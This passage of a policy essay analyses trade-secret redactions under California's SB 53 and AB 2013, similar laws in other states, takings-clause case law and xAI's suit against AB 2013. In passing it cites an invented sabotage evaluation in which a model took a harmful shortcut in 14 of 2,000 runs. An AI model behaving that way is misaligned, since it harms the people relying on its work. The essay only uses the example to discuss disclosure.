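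Anthropic took a milder position and supported the bill. It told the committee that SB 53 applied "trust but verify" through disclosure rather than prescriptive technical mandates. It also argued that without such a law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. These statements show that Anthropic was content with a law that has few outside checks on redactions, not that it opposes such checks.

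People may also write less candidly if they expect outsiders to read their work. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak might say so bluntly in an internal assessment but much more vaguely in a public one. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and neither Anthropic nor the trade bodies made it in the letters the committee quoted. The Meta employee in *Kadrey* who wrote a message worrying about regulators presumably did not expect a judge to quote it. The argument has less force against SB 53, which requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, not the assessments themselves. Employees can be blunt in the internal version whatever the rule on redactions.

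Officials may also lack the expertise to overrule a company on a technical question. In *Comet*, even the expert witnesses disagreed about what a competitor could have worked out. A state office reviewing AI redactions would need people who know what other developers already know, and many of those people work for the developers. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, so his office probably had little of this expertise when SB 53 took effect. But funding could ease a staff shortage, and New York and Illinois will both charge large developers to fund the administration of their laws.

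### What SB 53 allows

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the committee that developers would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer make redactions in the documents it publishes under the law's transparency rules if they are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

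Commercial sensitivity is not on that list. A developer that removes a test result only because rivals would quote it to customers has to show that the result is a trade secret or find another permitted ground. SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret", so a court would probably use the definition in California's Civil Code. The law also doesn't specify how strictly a court should read "necessary", which could require a developer to cut a phrase instead of a whole page, much as the sealing rules do.

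The published version must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer can therefore shorten its explanation if a full one would reveal the secret. Hattingh pointed out that the drafts he examined in 2025 had no specific rules for what counts as sufficient justification. The enacted text has none either, so a label such as "test procedure, trade secret" might be enough. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

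SB 53 gives no one the right to demand the unredacted text. Even the Attorney General would have to rely on general powers of investigation, or sue first and request the text in discovery. The Office of Emergency Services sees only the developer's own summaries.

Earlier proposals were stricter. SB 1047, a broader bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept risk assessments of models used internally out of the public documents.

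Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. One of the violations is failing to publish a "compliant document". The penalty clause doesn't mention improper redactions, but a document with a redaction that the law doesn't permit is presumably not compliant. The clause also doesn't let a court order the developer to publish the redacted text, though the Attorney General might be able to get such an order under California's general law against unfair business practices.

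### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally gave officials more access. It would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment containing the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the right to see unredacted protocols by repealing the earlier text and replacing it with a redaction clause almost identical to California's.

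The final version does give New York officials one way to seek full frameworks. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. If the office tried to use this power to ask for full versions, a developer could reply that the legislature had just repealed that requirement.

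Illinois also adopted California's redaction clause, but the same law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and keep them confidential, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

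The redaction clause is in the section that the auditor has to check, so a material breach of it should appear in the audit report. The developer then applies its own redactions to that report before publishing it and sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. If an auditor wrote that a blacked-out test result was not a trade secret, the developer would struggle to justify removing the criticism, but it could remove the result again. Readers would learn that somebody who had seen the text disagreed with the redaction, which is more than they would learn under SB 53.

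Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous trade secret claims. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois measure, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. At least two of the largest developers are apparently willing to let an outsider read their full text under strict conditions.

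Michigan's proposal would give the state the most access. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), introduced by Representative Sarah Lightner, lets a developer redact what is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. But the Attorney General could inspect the unredacted document on request. In a yearly audit, the auditor would have to report any breach of the redaction rules, and the auditor, not the developer, could redact the audit report. LegiList's *HB 4668* lists the bill's last action as a referral to the House Committee on Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

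| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has an explicit right to the unredacted text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The developer's auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
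| Michigan, House Bill 4668 | Apparently still a bill | The Attorney General and the developer's auditor | $1 million per violation, and a court can also issue orders |

### Redactions under SB 53 so far

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (December 2025). By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

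Nobody appears to have counted the redactions in these frameworks and the accompanying transparency reports, or compared how developers justify them, in published work. There also seems to be no public record of a challenge to a redaction under SB 53, or of any other enforcement of the law. The lack of challenges is weak evidence that the redactions are sound, because the law has been in force for less than a year and the Attorney General may not have seen any of the hidden text.

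Anthropic's risk reports contain marked redactions, but the company publishes them under its own policy. The redaction clause in SB 53 covers only documents published to comply with that law, so the reports are a poor guide to how developers use the clause. Anthropic's policy also allows it to redact commercially sensitive text that contains no intellectual property, as METR found it had done once. SB 53 would allow such a redaction only on one of the grounds listed in the law.

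A count of redactions would also miss whatever developers left out without marking it, and SB 53 gives them a lot of discretion over what to include. Under the bill, they describe their approach to each topic in the framework and summarise their risk assessments and the results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

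In the hypothetical sabotage test described earlier, for example, the model took the harmful shortcut in 14 of 2,000 runs. A developer that reported this result in its transparency report but blacked out the numbers would have to explain the redaction. If it wrote instead that the model "rarely" took the shortcut, it would not have to explain the missing numbers, because the duty applies only to text that the developer removes.

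Omissions of this kind may already be common. The Future of Life Institute criticised the new frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. A reader can't tell whether a developer has no numerical threshold or has one and prefers not to publish it. The law firm ZwillGen has warned companies that too much redaction can undercut their disclosures, but vague writing can do so just as easily.

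### The checks on a developer's judgement

Defenders of SB 53 can point to rules in the law that should discourage abuse. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A redaction could break these rules if it made the remaining text misleading, for example if a developer called a model safe and blacked out the test that showed otherwise.

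It is less clear that a false claim of trade secrecy would break these rules, because such a claim concerns the information's value to competitors, not catastrophic risk. SB 53 also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would probably cover a company with an arguable trade secret claim. Michigan's bill is broader in one respect, since it would also forbid materially misleading omissions.

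SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text for five years. Without this duty, a developer could permanently delete a passage, and nobody could later establish what it contained. Some secrets will become common knowledge within those five years, but the law doesn't require the developer to restore text that no longer needs protection.

Employees are the most likely to know that a redaction is unjustified. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law. They could report an unlawful redaction without showing that the model is dangerous, and the developer can't use a contract to stop them.

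Employees who report concerns have fairly strong protections on paper. An employee who claims retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, and a court can award a successful employee legal fees. Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

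SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover everyone who might see the redacted text. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in September 2025, so the protections exclude outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Employees whose work doesn't involve critical safety risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois copied most of California's protections, but New York's act has none, according to DLA Piper.

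Federal law protects some of the people whom SB 53 leaves out. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), employees, contractors and consultants cannot be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for confidential reports to officials or lawyers. Employers must mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages or attorney fees from a worker they did not notify.

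This immunity does not by itself stop a company from firing an employee or ending a contract. It also requires a suspected violation of law. A developer that cuts too much from a voluntary report may have broken only its own policy, so an employee who took the missing text to an official might not be protected.

### The objection that nobody has to look

All of these checks can go unused because no official has to examine a redaction. The Attorney General can go five years without asking what a developer removed, after which the developer may destroy the text. Hattingh argued that, without a way to test developers' claims, the law in effect presumes their redactions are valid. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) makes the broader criticism that SB 53 secures "disclosure of intent", whereas adequate regulation would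 require verified compliance.

Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't require anyone to inspect every document. A developer that hides a failed safety test has to worry for years that one of its employees will report it. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with penalties if they broke them. This reply is reasonable for flagrant abuse, which several employees would probably recognise. However, a $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, and damage to a developer's reputation may deter it more.

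Deterrence works less well when a trade secret claim is doubtful. In the invented example, it was hard to say whether copying test tasks from the company's own logs was a trade secret. An employee who saw the developer redact that sentence would have little reason to suspect a violation or report one. A developer could redact many such sentences in good faith, and readers would lose useful information.

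Defenders have a better reply, which is that SB 53 lets developers decide how much to write. If officials could contest every redaction, a cautious company might publish a vague summary instead of a detailed passage with parts blacked out. Readers would then no longer see that something had been withheld or get an explanation for it. This is a serious drawback, though legislators could reduce it by specifying what a framework or report must contain.

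Most of the arguments for developer control are arguments against publication. If an official reads the full text in confidence, competitors learn nothing unless the official leaks it. The trade bodies' concern about the security of state systems is fair, but a state could send its reviewers to read the text at the developer's offices. Illinois lets developers require their auditors to do this. The shortage of expert staff is harder to fix. There is a good case for letting developers decide first what to redact, but a much weaker one for making their decision final.

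## The case that forced disclosure takes developers' property

Some developers argue that even a well-informed official should not be able to make them publish a trade secret, because the secret belongs to them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government, and also the states, from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a trade secret is property and publication destroys it, a state that orders publication owes the company money. A state that provides no way to compensate the company might not be able to order publication at all.

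AI companies have a particular reason to argue that forced disclosure takes their property, because the law gives them few other ways to protect their work. Musser (2026) explained in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that patents cover only inventions that a company can define precisely. Copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack because a mathematical process produces them. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data selection and accumulated know-how, which only trade secret law protects.

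### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The argument rests on a dispute about pesticides. Before selling a pesticide, manufacturers had to register it with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. In 1978 Congress authorised the EPA to disclose most such data to the public, even if that revealed trade secrets. Congress also let the EPA rely on one company's data when it considered a rival's application. The EPA could disclose manufacturing processes only if it first found this necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

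Monsanto sued, and a trial judge permanently blocked the new provisions. The judge thought the product's label and the EPA's decision to register it already gave the public enough assurance. The case is close to the question about AI safety reports because the dispute was over test results that bear on safety, not a product's formula.

The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. The Court noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that it passes to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The right is mainly the power to exclude others, so disclosure ends the property interest even if the company can still use the information.

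The Court did not check whether Monsanto's data were secret or valuable. The EPA had agreed that much of the material contained or related to trade secrets, so Monsanto did not have to prove it.

The Court considered separately whether disclosure would be a taking. It listed three factors: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning the company's justified reliance on the information staying secret. The Court found the last factor strong enough to decide the question, and the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

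| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal law provided at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide law did not address disclosure of safety data. A general criminal statute punished officials who revealed trade secrets without legal authority | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose data that it agreed were secret | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and Monsanto had marked them |
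| From October 1, 1978 | The law gave notice that the EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

Only the explicit promise in the middle period created an expectation that the Constitution protected. Before 1972 Monsanto had only the criminal statute and the government's habit of keeping such data private. The Court thought that a company in an industry long subject to public concern and regulation should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure.

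Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. She saw no reason why the 1972 clause, which mostly carried no penalty, gave companies more assurance than a statute under which officials could be prosecuted. Her objection seems strong, but the majority's view is the law.

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms for submitting data. It argued that the government could not make it give up property in return for a registration. The Court replied that voluntarily submitting data to gain a registration "can hardly be called a taking" if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. It also pointed out that Monsanto had kept submitting data and expanding its research.

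In *Monsanto*, the Court threw out the order that had blocked disclosure. It held that, even for data from the middle period, a judge should not block a taking for a public purpose if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Monsanto could seek compensation for those six years' worth of data under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims against the federal government, but it could not keep the data from the public. The Court added that Congress, not judges, should decide how much the public gets to see, and that disclosure can be an effective check on the EPA's decisions.

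### Philip Morris v. Reilly

A later case, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, gave companies a stronger precedent. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the added ingredients in each brand, by relative amount, which the state could have made public. In 2002 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for the companies.

According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court accepted that protecting public health might be a compelling purpose but found the law poorly tailored to it. The court also thought the law's speculative gains did not justify the enormous harm of losing the secrets.

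The three judges disagreed on the reasoning. Holland & Knight (2004), a law firm, reported that Judge Juan Torruella, who ruled for the companies, and Judge Kermit Lipez, who dissented, both applied a three-factor test. Musser explains that the other judge in the majority thought publishing a secret destroys the whole property right and is therefore a taking, with no need to weigh factors. Torruella was thus the only judge who ruled for the companies by weighing the factors, which makes the decision a poor guide to how another court would reason.

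In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated a pesticide registration as a benefit that the government could offer in return for data. The First Circuit widened the protection for trade secrets by holding that Massachusetts gave tobacco companies no substantial benefit in return for their lists, and that it could not require them to give up a secret in order to sell a legal product. The distinction is rather thin, since a pesticide registration is also permission to sell something.

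The second difference was the remedy. Monsanto could only seek money, whereas the tobacco companies obtained an order stopping the state. Musser attributes this to the Massachusetts law having no way to compensate the companies. He knows of no other case of a court striking down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without payment. The decision does not bind courts in California, but it is an obvious precedent for an AI company to cite there.

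### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it.

The summary must cover at least twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces. Developers must name the datasets' sources or owners and explain how the data serve the system's purpose. They must describe the types of data and give the number of data points, though general ranges are enough. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. The remaining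 topics are cleaning and other processing, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and any use of synthetic data.

Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, as *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) notes. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and systems developed for national security. A developer can't leave out a topic because the answer is a trade secret, but it can often keep the answer general. In practice, the words "high-level" in AB 2013 may give developers much of the protection that the redaction clause gives them in SB 53.

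Nobody has settled how much detail AB 2013 requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out that the law doesn't define "high-level summary" and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance by January. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own, so the Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

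### What xAI said its secrets were

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It soon asked for a preliminary injunction against enforcement of the law. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them.

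xAI argued that rivals who learned its sources would immediately try to acquire the ones they lacked. Knowing the amount of data would help them find gaps in their own training, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI considered most useful. As evidence of secrecy, the company described confidentiality agreements, need-to-know access that expires when a project ends, and simulated security breaches.

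xAI said less about what made its data unusual. To show how a source could be valuable, it wrote that many developers looking for legal data might use the websites of federal and state courts, while others might use less obvious sources such as Justia, a free legal website, or the Government Publishing Office. This was an example about the industry, and xAI did not claim that its own models were trained on either source.

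AB 2013 also asks for some of the claimed secrets more directly than others. The claim about sources is the strongest because the law asks for sources or owners. If xAI had licensed a private archive that no rival knew about, naming the owner would tell rivals where to seek a license. The claim about size is weaker because developers may give general ranges. The claim about cleaning is also weak because the law asks whether a developer processed the data and for what purpose, but doesn't ask for the method. Hattingh made the similar point that a developer with a new filtering rule could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

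xAI put its takings claim in two forms. Its more ambitious theory was that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, with no weighing of factors, because it destroys the right to exclude others. Hattingh knew of no case in which that theory had succeeded for trade secrets, although one judge in *Philip Morris* accepted something close to it. He also thought it an awkward fit, since the state would extinguish the secret, not acquire it.

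xAI's fallback was the three-factor test. On expectations, the company said it had no reason to suspect that it might have to disclose this information, and that AB 2013 came to its attention only a year after it began work. It started developing models in spring 2023, and the governor signed the law in September 2024.

This argument is stronger for some models than for others. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the signing, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 after it, in February and July 2025. For any data it gathered for the later two after the signing, xAI was in roughly the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because it knew the terms and chose to go ahead. Even for the earlier models, nobody had promised xAI secrecy, and under *Monsanto* the law's silence was not enough to create a reasonable expectation of it. xAI could answer that pesticide makers had lived with regulation for decades, whereas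 hardly any rules for generative AI existed in 2023. Hattingh, however, argues from the same fact that a company in a new industry with unsettled rules should expect regulation to follow.

The two sides also disagreed about what the public would gain. xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details about datasets. Hattingh replied that the information is useful to researchers and journalists as well as consumers. They could check whether a model had seen test questions in training, which would inflate its scores, or how exposed it was to data poisoning, where someone plants manipulated data in a model's training material. But Musser warns that even high-level information about how a developer collects data can help an attacker plan the poisoning. Both could be right, and whether the benefits outweigh the risk probably depends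 on how specific the summary is.

### Why the district court refused an injunction

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal rejected xAI's attempt to block California's AI training-transparency law. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*, he found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" had not shown that its datasets differed from competitors' in a way that merited protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

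Bernal's objection matches the legal test. xAI had explained in fair detail how it guards its data but said very little about why the data are different, and a company can guard a list of websites even if every other developer uses the same ones.

Bernal ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and the company could still produce better evidence later in the case. He did not find that xAI has no trade secrets, or that a state may order a company to publish real ones.

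He also rejected xAI's other two claims at this stage. xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection, because the disclosures can help people choose between models. A consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. But he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing" on this claim, because further evidence might show that dataset summaries are of little use to consumers. On the claim that the law is too vague to follow, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

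### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. Sokhansanj described both as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a disclosure the next day in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a document mainly about safety. It told the court that this was a precaution. xAI called the disclosure high-level and limited, and said it revealed no trade secrets.

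That statement is awkward for xAI's case because, if its limited disclosure satisfies AB 2013, the company has complied without losing anything. xAI answers that California might find the disclosure insufficient and demand more. It is therefore objecting to a stricter reading of the law that the state has not yet adopted. Sokhansanj thought the claim would become much weaker if the Attorney General accepted summaries like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI would then probably have to show that a similar summary would cause it a loss that those companies did not suffer.

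Compliance with AB 2013 has so far revealed little to the public. Hattingh thought it would be highly unusual for information as general as what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed to be a trade secret. The law's vagueness protects it from a takings claim but also makes it less useful to anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on. If the Attorney General or a later law demanded more detail, the public would learn more, and a claim like xAI's would become more plausible.

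### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March 2026 (case No. 26-1591). In its opening brief that May it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on July 15. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported that Bonta defended the required disclosures as "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models.

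Several outside groups advised the court in amicus briefs supporting the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summaries to ingredient labels. It noted that AB 2013 does not require developers to hand over their datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed First Amendment standard to laws that require accurate information about products.

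A third brief came from AI researchers and two organisations, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises their view that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. They warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material, and questions from the tests used to evaluate the model.

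The first two of these briefs focus on free speech and mostly don't address the property claim. This strategy makes sense because Bernal thought only the speech claim gave xAI a real chance. The speech claim is also the broader threat to transparency laws, because a developer can object on free-speech grounds to a disclosure that contains no secrets, and a trade secret exemption like the one in SB 53 would not resolve that objection. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts feared a ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could undo other transparency laws.

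CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case, forecast a decision before the end of 2026. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not heard argument or ruled by early December. It could uphold Bernal's order without deciding when forced disclosure is a taking, by agreeing that xAI described its secrets too vaguely.

### A challenge that tests the claim

A company that challenges a disclosure law as a taking of its property has to describe to a judge the secrets it wants to protect. xAI, which sued to avoid describing its datasets to the public, lost the first round because it had not given the court enough detail about them. It could have asked to file a fuller description under seal, which would have let Bernal compare its data with what other developers use. Bernal wanted much the same kind of detail that plaintiffs must give to identify their secrets in theft cases,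 although the rules for those cases do not govern a suit against a state.

A legal challenge doesn't always test whether a trade secret is real. In *Monsanto*, the EPA conceded that the company had trade secrets, so the Supreme Court could go straight to the constitutional question. If California had made the same concession about training data, Judge Bernal would have had to decide the harder question of whether AB 2013 takes property. A government that wants to know whether a claimed secret is real should make the company prove it.

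The test also works only because AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. xAI had to disclose, sue, or risk breaking the law. Under SB 53, a developer with the same doubtful claim could redact the passage and write a short justification without going to court. Sokhansanj describes such exemptions as a safety valve that lowers the risk of a takings claim. They can spare a state years of litigation, but they also let weak claims survive because nobody has to defend them in court.

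### Whether today's exemptions bind later legislators

Hattingh argues that the outcome of xAI's case will help determine what AI developers can reasonably expect to keep secret. Once developers have built their commercial strategies on those expectations, he says, legislators will find it harder to change the rules. He thinks there is still time to set reasonable expectations because the industry is new and its legal position is unsettled.

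If he is right, generous exemptions could strengthen later takings claims. If California repealed SB 53's redaction clause in 2030 and ordered developers to publish the full text of their old safety reports, a developer could compare itself to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. It could argue that it had designed its tests and written its reports while a statute allowed it to keep the details secret.

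The best reply is that SB 53 contains no promise like the one Congress made in 1972, when it told companies that the EPA would not disclose data they submitted if they marked the data as trade secrets and the EPA agreed. SB 53 only lets developers leave secrets out of what they publish, and does not address what a later law may require. Their situation looks more like that of companies before 1972, when the government had not yet decided whether to disclose the data. Monsanto lost its claim over data submitted in that period, despite the criminal statute.

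Legislators can also change the terms for the future, as Congress did in 1978. A stricter law that covered only models released after it took effect would give developers notice. Readers would still lack the older reports, but this would matter less each year as developers replaced their models.

This reply is persuasive but not conclusive. A court that found *Philip Morris* more convincing than *Monsanto* might not accept that a developer agrees to disclosure simply by continuing to sell its product. Musser reports that some scholars think a takings claim fails if the government never promised secrecy, while others think the government cannot make a company give up its property as a condition of a licence.

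The risk summaries that larger developers send to the state under SB 53 are exempt from public-records law, and that exemption comes closer to the promise in *Monsanto*. A developer could plausibly say that it wrote its summaries candidly because of that protection. Hattingh's argument seems strongest for documents like these, which companies give the state in confidence, and weaker for passages they redact themselves.

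Careful drafting could remove much of the remaining risk. Musser advises legislators not to promise permanent secrecy, to specify when information may become public, and to set up a procedure for compensation. The pesticide law sent some disputes over payment to arbitration before a company could go to court. With a similar procedure, a judge would have less reason to strike down a whole disclosure law, as the First Circuit did. A state might worry about the cost of compensation, since nobody knows what a secret about training data is worth. But a developer seeking compensation would have to identify the secret and prove its value, which would be difficult if it had exaggerated its claim.

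## The case for a public authority that reviews redactions

xAI had to describe its secrets to a judge because AB 2013 gave it no trade secret exemption and it chose to sue. Supporters of public review want every developer that withholds text from a safety document to face a similar test, without anybody having to go to court first. An official would read the full text, ask for evidence that each missing passage is secret and valuable, and send back the passages that don't qualify.

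Their core argument is that a trade secret claim nobody can contest is in effect valid, whether or not it meets the legal definition. Under SB 53, the developer is usually the one who applies that definition, so in practice a trade secret is whatever the developer believes it to be. Tax law would work in much the same way if taxpayers chose their own deductions and no tax office could ask for receipts.

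The argument doesn't depend on developers being dishonest. An unnecessary redaction does a company very little harm, so even a scrupulous lawyer will probably lean towards redacting. The broad definition of a trade secret makes this easy. Hattingh mentions a history of companies claiming trade secrecy when pressed to disclose information, even workforce diversity data.

### A limit for information the public needs

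Checking whether redactions are valid would solve only part of the problem, because a passage can be a genuine trade secret and still be needed to understand a risk. Hattingh therefore made two proposals in September 2025, when SB 53 and similar bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan were still drafts.

His first proposal is a public-interest limit. A developer could not redact a trade secret if, without it, readers would not be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's measures against them. The developer could still redact the passage for another reason, such as public safety, and less important secrets would stay protected. Legislators could add fixed rules, such as one that always exempts model weights.

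In the invented sabotage test, the developer would have to publish the result, 14 in 2,000, even if a court thought it was a trade secret. The limit would probably also favour publishing that the tasks came from real logs, since readers need this to judge how realistic the test was. The developer could keep the exact step number, 40, hidden because readers can judge the test without it.

Hattingh thinks the burden on developers would be acceptable. Unless someone contests a redaction, the limit applies only if the developer itself concludes that the public needs the secret, that the substance can't be conveyed in another way, and that there is no other ground for redacting. This makes the limit easy to comply with but weak, because a developer has a strong incentive not to reach that conclusion. Hattingh accepts that, without a way to challenge redactions, the limit might have little effect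 on what companies redact.

Such a limit has precedents. California's Public Resources Code already denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks can require disclosure of safety information even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would offer developers a safe harbour if they published certain information, and would let them redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to the product's safety.

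Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, argue that public-interest exceptions to trade secret protection are likely to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. The worry about uncertainty is fair, since nobody can specify in advance what counts as reasonably informing the public about a catastrophic risk. But trade secret law is also vague about what counts as "reasonable" protection, and courts settle those disputes case by case. The objection therefore seems to be mainly a reason to name someone to decide. A public-interest exception would also make companies publish genuine secrets, which would strengthen their argument that the state has taken their property.

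### A procedure for contesting redactions

Hattingh's second proposal is a four-step procedure. The developer submits its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who evaluates them against the legal standard. If the attorney general wants to reject a redaction, the developer can defend it or suggest another way to disclose the substance. A revised document then comes out.

The chance to suggest alternative wording may be the most useful part of a review. A developer that wanted to hide its use of logs could offer to write that the tasks "closely resembled real engineering work". Readers would learn most of what they need without the developer revealing its method to rivals.

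Hattingh left three choices open, and they could matter more than the wording of the standard. One is who bears the burden of proof. Whether the sentence about logs is a trade secret depends on whether other laboratories already use the technique. If the developer has to prove its claim, it could submit a search of the published research and a specialist's statement, and it would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. If the attorney general has to disprove the claim, the office would need to find a rival that uses the technique. Rivals keep their methods secret too, so most doubtful redactions would survive. Putting the burden on the developer would match the rule in trade secret lawsuits.

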